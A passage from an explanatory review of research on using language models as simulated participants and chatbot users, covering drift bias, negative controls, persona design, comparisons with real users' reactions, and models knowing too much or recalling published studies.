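Drift can also hide a real effect. If the technical coach actually lowered everyone's rating by 2.4 points, athletes would give it 5.6 and others 1.6. With 80% athletes its simulated average would be 4.8, exactly the same as the general coach's. Lin and colleagues write the relationship as

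true effect = simulated effect − drift bias,

where the drift bias is the difference that the two mixes of people would produce if both had the same coach. The bias can have either sign, so a researcher can't correct for it by assuming that simulated effects are always too large.

The same applies to Anna. Reply B, which is a question about what work her colleagues had in mind, may suggest an Anna who left some tasks undone. Reply A, which is a statement that she is plainly doing her best, suggests an Anna who worked hard and has more reason to be angry. If the simulated Anna is calmer after reply B, part of the difference may come from the model's assumptions about her work. Randomly assigning the replies to simulated Annas wouldn't prevent this, because the model makes those assumptions after the assignment.

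### What else changes with a price

The objection goes back to Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, which they have since revised with newer models. They had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the usual one. The model also filled in missing details: what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost, and how many days remained before the product expired. All three rose with the current price, even though raising a price today can't change what a customer paid in the past.

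The simulated purchases were also implausible, because they rose with the price before falling, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. When they asked 1,000 people about the same products, of whom 991 passed the attention checks, purchases fell as the price rose. The model may have treated a very low price as a sign of cheap competitors or food about to expire.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $4" can mean that an experimenter set the price at $4 and changed nothing else. It can also mean that the customer happened to find it at $4, in which case the price is a clue about the shop, the product and the customer. The two readings call for different answers, and no model can give both to the same prompt.

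### Asking about traits the condition can't change

A researcher can look for drift by asking the simulated user about something the condition couldn't have changed. Epidemiologists call such a measure a negative control outcome. For example, the researcher could ask Anna whether her colleagues had ever complained about her before today. Neither reply can affect earlier complaints, so the share of yes answers should be the same in both conditions.

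How confident she feels would be a bad control, because reply B might make her more confident. Her country of birth is also a poor choice, because it can stay the same while the model changes how she tends to take criticism. A useful control must be something the condition can't affect, but it must also be closely related to the unstated traits that affect her reaction.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the answers with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in the share of each answer:

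TVD = ½ Σ | P(answer | A = 1, L) − P(answer | A = 0, L) |.

If 20% of simulated Annas report an earlier complaint after reply A and 60% do after reply B, the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This means 40% of the answers in one condition would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Small samples inflate this distance because it can't be negative, so chance differences add to it instead of cancelling out. For a yes-or-no trait that applies to half of the simulated users, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five, even when nothing has drifted. Comparing two batches of runs from the same condition shows how much distance chance alone produces. Repeated runs also don't count as additional people. Kutzner and colleagues recommend analysing runs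 of one model as related observations and randomising where and how the prompt presents the information that changes.

It is possible to hold the chance element fixed as well. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe the choice of the next token as picking the token w with the largest value of

ℓ(w) + U(w),

where ℓ(w) is the model's score for that token, given the text so far, and U(w) is a random number. After observing a sentence, they infer random numbers that could have produced it and reuse them after altering the model. The result is what that particular sentence would have been, whereas an ordinary second run is a fresh draw.

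A researcher could adapt this to Anna by using the same random numbers for both replies. This would remove noise but not prevent drift, because the different reply would still change the scores ℓ(w), and with them the kind of person the model plays. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that other ways of drawing the tokens would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Averaging many runs is a simpler way to estimate an average effect.

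### Fixing more traits

If the model keeps changing what it assumes about Anna, the obvious remedy is to specify more of her. The procedure that Lin and colleagues propose does this in small steps:

1. Run each persona many times in both conditions. In separate branches of the conversation, ask for the reaction and for the control traits, so that one answer can't influence another.
2. Calculate the distance between the control answers. Stop if it is small enough.
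3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users in both conditions about further traits. Pool the answers, giving each condition equal weight, and draw one set at random for each persona.
4. Add these traits to the persona prompt in both conditions and start again, without the earlier conversation.

In the coaching example, 80% of the answers from one condition and 20% from the other describe an athlete, so the pool is half athletes. The random draw makes about half of the personas athletes with both coaches and the rest non-athletes with both. The differences are then 8 − 8 and 4 − 4, which are both zero, so the false effect disappears. Drawing at random also keeps the simulated population varied, whereas giving everyone the most common answer would remove that variation.

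Lin and colleagues tried the procedure on six models, starting from personas defined only by age and sex. In the survey experiment, the simulated person read a statement supporting either stricter border security or immigration reform, then rated how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. The controls included race, citizenship, party, ideology, and views on five other issues, such as gun violence and climate change.

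The controls differed substantially between the conditions before any correction, most of all in the small model Gemma-3-4B. Some of this difference may not be drift, since reading about border security could slightly shift a real person's view on terrorism, but it shouldn't change their race.

Adding region, income, education and marital status to the personas at first made the difference larger for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. The difference began to shrink with religion and kept shrinking with traits closer to the subject, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. Demographic profiles, which are what most persona prompts contain, therefore do not always prevent drift.

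In the other experiments, a chatbot recommended a book or a film, with instructions to speak either well or badly of it. The simulated user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Fixing more traits clearly reduced drift for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for two versions of Qwen3 with films. It had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

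Some of the flat results may be due to the test rather than the models. In the book experiment, demographic controls barely differed between conditions for some models, yet the estimated effect kept changing as the personas grew more detailed. GPT-OSS also often refused to answer the control questions, and equal refusal rates in both conditions would look like stability.

Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. The film results fit this explanation, since the two weakest models drifted very little, but the survey results don't, since the smallest model drifted most.

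### Do the corrections bring simulations closer to people?

Lin and colleagues test internal validity, meaning whether the difference between two simulated conditions is due to the condition. They don't compare their corrected effects with human ones. Their survey questions come with human answers, but those respondents hadn't read the two statements about immigration, and no people talked to the biased recommenders. In most cases the estimated effects stabilized after a few rounds, which suggests that adding more traits of the same kind would have changed them little, though the stable values could still be wrong.

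The procedure can also change the whole simulated population. When Lin and colleagues tracked Gemma-4-31B through the survey experiment, some traits became more or less common from round to round, similarly in both conditions. The comparison between conditions may then be fair but describe a different group from the one the researcher started with.

Gui and Toubia do have human data, and these give a reason not to add traits indefinitely. They simulated a panel of people who had taken part in the same pricing study, and measured how far the simulated purchase rates were from the real ones at each price:

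| Traits in the persona prompt | Average error in the purchase rate |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic traits | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 25 traits | 0.203 |
| All 30 traits | 0.193 |

A single trait closely related to shopping cut the error by more than half, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that relevant traits help most. Adding more traits, such as numeracy and attitudes to the environment, then undid about three quarters of the gain. Gui and Toubia attribute this to a model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Real shoppers often don't know what a competing brand costs, but when Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing cola at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more.

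The errors in the table are for purchase rates, so they don't directly show how well each prompt predicted the effect of a price change. Gui and Toubia also added the traits in only one order. Still, a researcher who added traits until the control answers matched could end up with less drift but a worse match with people. For example, if Anna's prompt mentions an earlier complaint, the two copies of her will share that history but may both become preoccupied with it.

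Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error of every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. After they trained the model on human purchase data, its error was 0.113 with the explanation and 0.134 without it.

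However, the prompt with the explanation also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. For Anna, such a prompt would explain that a random draw chose between replies A and B, and ask how someone like her reacts to the one she got. That makes the simulation more like a forecast, and nobody has shown that this approach works for emotional reactions.

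Even without drift, a simulation can get a human effect wrong, because the model may misrepresent how people react. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, write that a randomised comparison of people is correct by design, while one of simulated people is correct "only by assumption". In their test on an archive of headline experiments, the uncorrected simulation recovered only 39% of the human effect.

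### Persuaded, or a different person?

When a simulated person changes an opinion after reading an argument, the argument may have persuaded that person, or the model may have inferred a person who agreed with it from the start. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) provide a large set of such changes in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models Claude, DeepSeek and Llama and hid one user's last message in each. GPT-5.2 then predicted whether that user's final stance on the AI model would be negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). Its predictions matched the stance it assigned to the hidden message in 77.6% of cases.

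Next, they rewrote only the last message from someone other than the user and predicted the user's stance again. The table shows the average change in predicted stance, including results from a repeat of the test on 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and SpaceX's share offering.

| New version of the other person's message | AI models | Four other topics |
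|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| New arguments | +0.080 | +0.061 |
| Meme | +0.088 | +0.051 |

A change of 0.08 means that, on balance, eight users in a hundred moved one step. Zhang and colleagues also report it as a 45% rise, which sounds larger because the average stance started at only 0.179.

The near-zero average effect of paraphrasing is reassuring, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. But when Nakajima had GPT-4.1 play a repeated game without a persona, replacing and moving one sentence of the instructions raised cooperation from 0 to 37 out of 40.

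The other three changes are not clearly errors. The instructions for those rewrites were to produce text that would make the user more favourable, and the prediction prompt included an instruction for GPT-5.2 to consider how the discussion might influence the user. Real users might have shifted as much or more. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not test this, so their audit measures how sensitive the simulation is but does not show whether real users would be equally sensitive.

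To help distinguish persuasion from a change in who is being simulated, the researcher could ask the simulated user in both conditions what they thought of Claude the week before. A new argument can change a person's current opinion, but if it also changes the opinion they report having held last week, the model is probably simulating a different person. Real people also misremember their earlier opinions, so it would be safer to ask about past actions, such as whether the user had ever paid for Claude.

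### Changing one appraisal

None of these experiments varied an appraisal, but the same reasoning suggests that changing one appraisal in a prompt may shift others. If the prompt sets Anna's sense of control at 7 out of 10, the model may infer that she is senior to her colleagues, that she is on good terms with her manager, or that the accusation was mild. Any of these could lower her anger for reasons mostly unrelated to her sense of control. Swapping the appraisal reasoning in *CAREBench* carries the same risk, because it changes a whole written explanation at once.

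Holding every other appraisal constant can remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Anna's hope that things will improve, for example, may result from feeling in control. Appraisals also tend to go together in people, so a prompt that gives Anna great control and no hope may describe a very unusual person. Her seniority existed before the accusation, so it should be the same in both versions. The researcher can fix the facts of the accusation and Anna's position at work, let her later appraisals vary, and ask about her past in both versions to see whether she is still the same person.

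## Do simulated chatbot users react to replies as real users do?

Simulated users are usually more polite, more cooperative and more willing to continue than real users. How well their reactions adjust to changes in the chatbot's reply depends heavily on the model used to simulate them.

### Pushing back

Huang's study of WildChat compares real and simulated user reactions to the same chatbot replies. It used 1,777 conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged (855) or endorsed (922) a claim by the user. Huang gave each conversation, up to and including that reply, to a simulator, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which wrote the user's next message. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each of the real and simulated messages pushed back, without being told which were which.

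Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both challenges and endorsements, unlike the real users (20.5% and 8.2%). Huang's stance gap, D, is the simulated change minus the real one:

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points.

A negative D means that the simulated users respond less to the chatbot's stance than real users do. Luna also pushes back about 13 points too often on average, but D does not capture this because a constant error cancels out.

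The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. Luna responded to 21.2% of challenges by writing that ChatGPT had misread the request ("I meant ..."), while real users did so after 5.7%. Huang's main figures leave these messages out, but in a sample of 40, about half insisted on the original request in different words. Counting half of them as pushback would narrow the gap, D, to about −5 points, and counting all of them would make it +3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

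Other models gave different results, although the three Claude models played users in only 200 conversations.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
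| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

Sonnet and Opus came closer than Luna to the human effect, but they pushed back more than twice as often as real users did. Haiku pushed back slightly less often than real users, and its sample is too small to show whether its effect differs from Luna's or from the human effect.

### Does the simulated user object to disagreement or to mistakes?

Huang also had a model judge whether the position ChatGPT took was correct.

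| ChatGPT's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Whether Luna pushed back depended mostly on whether ChatGPT's reply was judged wrong, even when the reply agreed with the user. One real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. ChatGPT agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it fails.

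The table also shows that Luna did respond to stance, but in opposite directions that cancel in the overall figures. When ChatGPT was judged correct, Luna pushed back 5 points more after a challenge than after an endorsement, compared with 12 points more for real users. When ChatGPT was judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 9 points less after a challenge.

A simulated Anna could make the same kind of mistake. Reply A calls her colleagues' remark unfair. If the model infers that she probably did leave the hard tasks to others, it may simulate her disputing reply A, even though the real Anna thanked the chatbot.

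The correctness result needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged correctness, belongs to the same family as Luna. "Incorrect" may therefore partly mean "differs from these models' own answers". When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled a sample of the challenges, Luna's pushback rose from 25% after correct challenges to 50% after incorrect ones. Real users' pushback also roughly doubled, from 14% to 27%. Luna's still changed more in percentage points, but real users no longer seem indifferent to whether the chatbot is right.

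Huang tried two fixes. The first added real users' reactions to three similar replies with the same stance. This brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to the human one, but the effect of stance stayed near zero. The second instructed Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The effect of stance then rose to 12 points, compared with 10 for the real users in that sample. Most of the improvement came from Luna correcting its own character's claims less often. It disputed incorrect challenges about as much as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%). Because the prompt named the cue being tested, Luna may simply have followed the instruction.

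Because ChatGPT's challenges weren't random, D may partly reflect differences between users that their messages don't reveal. In the largest batch of conversations that Huang selected by a single method, D was −8 points, and its confidence interval just reached zero. The judge is another weakness, since it found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public labelled set. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 100 of the conversations instead, D was +2.

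### Randomly assigned assistants

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by randomising. Its 897 participants shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations, with each shopping task randomly assigned to a good assistant or a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant subtly misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, while average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

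The team then built three simulators. The first used only a prompt, the second also received similar human conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. The examples and fine-tuning data came only from conversations with the good assistant. With the bad assistant, the second and third simulators showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompt-only simulator matched these changes less well.

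This is the most direct test of a counterfactual reaction in a conversation. The result is fairly encouraging, and it differs from Huang's finding that examples didn't help. The shoppers' reactions may have been easier to predict because the bad assistant was obviously bad throughout a conversation, whereas Huang looked at reactions to a single reply. Meshi and colleagues also used a model to score the simulated users' frustration, but when it scored the human conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants.

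### Service tasks with real people

Developers often test assistants on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer asks for changes to an order or a flight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same assistant, built on GPT-5.2.

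Their index of faithfulness, the User-Sim Index, runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty, and reactions when things go wrong. The fifth compares the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares the ratings they give afterwards. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulator and rate H in people, the score is

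100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another and found an index of 92.7, which serves as a noise ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. A version of HumanLM, the model from Wu and colleagues, scored 46.9 despite its special training.

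Simulated customers made the assistant's work easier. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once. When something went wrong, people accused the assistant more often, while several simulators politely suggested another approach. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

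Simulated customers also rated the experience too favourably. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and its own willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher, on scales with three to five options. But it rated task success 0.15 points lower. The main study used one assistant, so it can't show whether the generous ratings would cancel out when a developer compares two replies.

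Describing these differences to the simulator didn't help in a small trial. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some of its behaviour became more human. The human comparison is also limited, since the participants were playing customers and had no real order or flight at stake.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the assistant's score depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

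They also gave 18 of the tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They grouped the tasks by how often the assistant had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then calculated the difference between the human and simulated success rates in each group. Among Americans, the average difference was 15.1 points. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and with 39.0% on tasks where three of the five had succeeded.

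Some of that difference comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks. An assistant that succeeds on a task 30% of the time still has about a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵). A second set of simulated runs would therefore probably have produced some successes on the "0%" tasks and some failures on the "100%" tasks, and would have shown how much of the 15.1 points was due to chance.

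The differences between groups of people are less likely to be due to chance in the grouping, because everyone did tasks from the same pool. The average difference was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%, against 50.6%), and a developer who tested only on simulated customers would have missed this.

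The wording of the assistant's replies can also affect how well a simulated user performs. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user long instructions about which bookings to try in which order. It followed them completely in 62.8% of cases when the assistant only named the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The repetition helped the simulator keep track of what it had tried. A developer comparing the two styles could easily mistake the higher rate for evidence that real users cope better with the second.

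### Customers who lose interest

People instructed to play a customer have no reason of their own to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid.

At three points in each sampled conversation, Chen had a model write the parent's next message based on the conversation so far. Another model rated how close each real and simulated message was to a purchase, from resisting (0) through exploring, engaging and considering to deciding (4). Simulated messages scored 0.40 points higher than real ones for parents who never paid, and 0.09 points higher for those who did. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while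 the simulated parent asked about the price.

Chen tried to fix this by telling the simulator that it might be uninterested or impatient. The errors became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the difference between the groups hardly changed (from 0.30 to 0.29 points). Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator still couldn't predict which users would lose interest.

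That conclusion asks too much of a simulator. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the parents write "no thanks" (0) and leave, and the other half ask the price (3) and later pay. A perfect simulator would produce each message half of the time, for an average of 1.5. Chen's method would put its error at +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, because it sorts the parents by a decision that the conversation so far doesn't reveal. A perfect simulator's errors should average zero over all parents, however. Weighting Chen's results by the real shares of buyers (28%) and non-buyers (72%) gives:

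| | Non-buyers | Buyers | All parents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

The ordinary simulator was clearly too interested, and the instruction nearly removed the average error.

Another of Chen's results doesn't depend on who eventually paid. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The rate was therefore about 42 points higher after a pitch than after a neutral question for real parents, and about 71 points higher for simulated ones. The sales agent chose when to pitch, so neither difference cleanly measures the pitch's causal effect, but a developer who relied on the simulation would overestimate how much interest a pitch produces. Chen reports this comparison only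 for the ordinary prompt.

### People and their simulated twins

The most favourable evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. Each person did this up to four times, once about their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then simulated a twin of each person from their demographics and what they had written about their values and the behaviour they wanted from AI. In one version the twin ranked the person's own four conversations, and in the other it held four new ones and ranked those.

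Across all participants, the strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.99 between people and twins in the first version and at 0.98 in the second. A high correlation is easier to reach with only four chatbots, and the first version still reversed the top two. But the twins also responded to many of the same qualities as people. Both groups were more likely to rank longer conversations first, by about the same amount, and both favored chatbots that were more specific or more flattering. Unlike the twins, people also favored chatbots whose friendliness presented them as companions.

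Within a conversation, twins reacted as people did in one respect. Kirk and colleagues had a model score each message from 1 to 10 for flattery and unwarranted agreement. When a chatbot's message scored one point higher, the user's next message scored 0.057 points higher, for both people and twins. But the twins' scores were much higher overall, averaging 3.41 compared with 1.18 for people. Simulator 2 also reproduced the effect but not the level.

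The match did not extend to the chatbot's next reply, which became more flattering after a more flattering message from a person but less flattering after one from a twin. For companion-like friendliness, the twins' own reactions to the chatbot also differed from people's. A longer simulated conversation can therefore drift away from a human one even if the simulated user's first reactions are about right.

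### Which reply would the person have preferred?

Kirk and colleagues tested whether LLM "twins" of real users could pick each person's favourite of four chatbots. The twins were right 40.1% of the time when they judged the person's own conversations and 32.3% of the time when they held new conversations with the chatbots themselves. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

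The study's rank correlation, Kendall's τ, can be used to estimate roughly how often two options are in the right order. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties the share in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Twin judges the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% |
| Twin holds its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% |
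| Person's ratings against the same person's ranking | 0.57 | 79% |

A simulated Anna of this kind would be only a little better than chance at choosing between the two replies for the real Anna. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators may do better.

Asking many simulated people reduces only the errors they don't share. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the chatbot shown first as the best in 44.9% of cases and the one shown last in 7.2%, while real people's choices were nearly even. A thousand twins who all saw reply A first would share this bias, so the developer should show each reply first in half of the comparisons. The developer could also follow *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which uses a person's earlier judgements as examples to predict whether they have any preference, and predicts which reply they prefer only if it predicts that they do.

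Having another model read the conversation and judge how Anna felt would not easily solve the problem. In Meshi and colleagues' data, a model's estimates of satisfaction correlated with shoppers' own ratings at only 0.165 (again Kendall's τ), and human observers did no better (0.155). The model's estimates correlated much more strongly with the observers' (0.579), the same pattern as in observers' ratings of emotion.

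Simulators trained on real conversations react somewhat more like real users. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to rate each reply privately before answering it. On 909 conversations about mathematics and writing, the average of these ratings correlated with real users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The ratings used for training were guesses that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from the conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), real users compared an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human data against one trained with a role-playing simulator, and the first won 57.3% of the comparisons.

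A simulation can reasonably suggest which of the two replies to Anna people like her would prefer on average, if the replies differ a good deal and the same simulator has reproduced real people's reactions to a similar change. Without such a check, a preference for reply B may only mean that the model disagreed with reply A, or that the simulated Anna was happy to plan a talk when the real Anna would have left the chat.

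## What else goes wrong with synthetic participants?

Synthetic participants vary too little, and they can turn into different people when the condition changes. They also fail in ways that come from how language models learn. A model's training text contains far more facts than any one person knows, and sometimes includes a report of the experiment a researcher wants to simulate. It also contains more about what people think they should do than about what they actually do. Finally, details of a prompt that a person would hardly notice can affect the model's answer.

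### Knowing too much

Simulated participants can be more accurate than real ones, a problem that appeared in one of the first attempts to replicate classic experiments with language models. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI's models complete records of experiments whose participants differed only in surname and title. The largest model reproduced the human findings on dividing money, on sentences that mislead the reader, and on obeying orders to give electric shocks. In the fourth experiment, participants estimated obscure quantities. Most of those simulated by the newer models, including GPT-4, gave perfectly correct answers, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models did not do this, so Aher and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes chatbots more truthful.

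They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. The girl in the story divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Telling a model to play someone less able doesn't remove what it has learned. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer 100 mathematics problems as a middle-school student who makes careless errors and gives up easily. OpenAI's o1 solved 99.0% with or without the instruction. As the student, it wrote hesitant, confused reasoning and then gave the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, and to 27.0% when a second prompt told it to check its response against the student's level and revise it. The study had no answers from real students, so we can't tell which of these scores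 is most realistic.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with real pupils, using 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had read short texts and answered questions about them. The pupils whose results served as the target got 68.7% right. Six models got between 95.6% and 98.5% right when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who sometimes makes mistakes. Random guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

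Balog and Bakken's remedy is to limit what the model can use. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In a second version, the model is given the question first and picks at most two facts that seem relevant. The table shows how far each average score was from the real pupils' average, and how well question difficulty for simulated pupils correlated with question difficulty for real ones.

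| | Difference in average score | Correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 3 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 31 points | 0.41 |
| Six models, ordinary prompt | 27 to 30 points | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Six models, four facts | 3 to 13 points | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Six models, two facts chosen for the question | 23 to 28 points | 0.29 to 0.46 |

With four facts, the simulated pupils made about the right number of mistakes but often on the wrong questions. Random guessing better predicted which questions were difficult, probably because some types of question are easier to guess. A teacher could use the four-fact version to estimate a class's average score, but not to predict which questions the class will struggle with.

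Knowledge that simulated people are supposed to lack can also affect their opinions. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated people that they had never heard of certain products, ingredients and organisations. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". When asked, the simulated people never claimed to know the real items. But on a seven-point scale, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points above the invented ones, and household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points below. All five models, from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, favoured the real items with a good record.

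Real names may sound more trustworthy even to people who have never heard them, and Lee and colleagues have no human ratings to rule this out. Their result still shows that asking simulated people what they know is a poor check on whether the model's knowledge affects their answers. A persona prompt can state that Anna knows nothing about psychology, but the model has learned what therapists recommend after criticism at work. The simulated Anna may therefore accept the offer in reply B more readily than the real Anna would.

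*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes another possible remedy, still at an early stage. A second model estimates how likely someone with the persona's background is to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the program has a 30% chance of accepting an answer that uses the fact. If it rejects the answer, it asks for a new one without the fact. This would make some simulated people better informed than others, as real people are, but only if the second model's estimates are accurate.

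### Having read the study

A model can match a published experiment by recalling its result, which makes replications of famous studies hard to interpret. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) argues that a model's simulated reactions should be more humanlike if it has already seen how people reacted, so any remaining disagreement with people is probably an underestimate.

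Researchers can test for recall by changing an experiment's content while keeping its structure. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants had to find the line that matched a reference line after several other people all gave the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37% of the time. Bose wrote one text version with line lengths and another with strings of invented symbols. In half the runs, the prompt also named the experiment.

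Three open-weight models conformed less than 1% of the time when the prompt gave no persona and didn't name the experiment. The table shows how often two of them conformed when the prompt named the experiment.

| | Line lengths | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeable persona | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, no persona | 83.3% | 39.2% |
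| gpt-oss-120B, agreeable persona | 96.7% | 85.8% |

A researcher who tested an agreeable Llama only on the familiar version would have found 46.2%, close enough to the human figure to call it a successful replication. The drop to 3.8% suggests that the model was reproducing a textbook case. Gpt-oss responded mainly to the name of the experiment. In some runs it stated the correct answer but then followed the group, perhaps because it treated the name as an instruction to conform. Bose used only one scenario for each version. The human results used for comparison came from the original kind of task, so we don't know how often people would conform with the symbols.

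Giving an experiment new content doesn't remove every kind of memory. Bose also had gpt-oss choose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. People choose the safe option about 50 percentage points more often when the options are described as gains rather than losses. When Bose named the experiment, the model's difference was 62 points for the textbook story and 79 for an invented one. Without the name, it was about 2 points for both. The model can't have recalled a result for a story Bose just invented, but it may have learned what results such experiments are supposed to produce.

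The story of Anna's accusation resembles one in a published questionnaire, so a researcher should write a new story and collect new human ratings for it. A model will still have learned that people who blame others tend to be angry, but this is acceptable because a good simulation needs such general knowledge. Recall is a problem when the model's training data included the particular study's result and the researcher treats a match with it as evidence that the model can predict new results.

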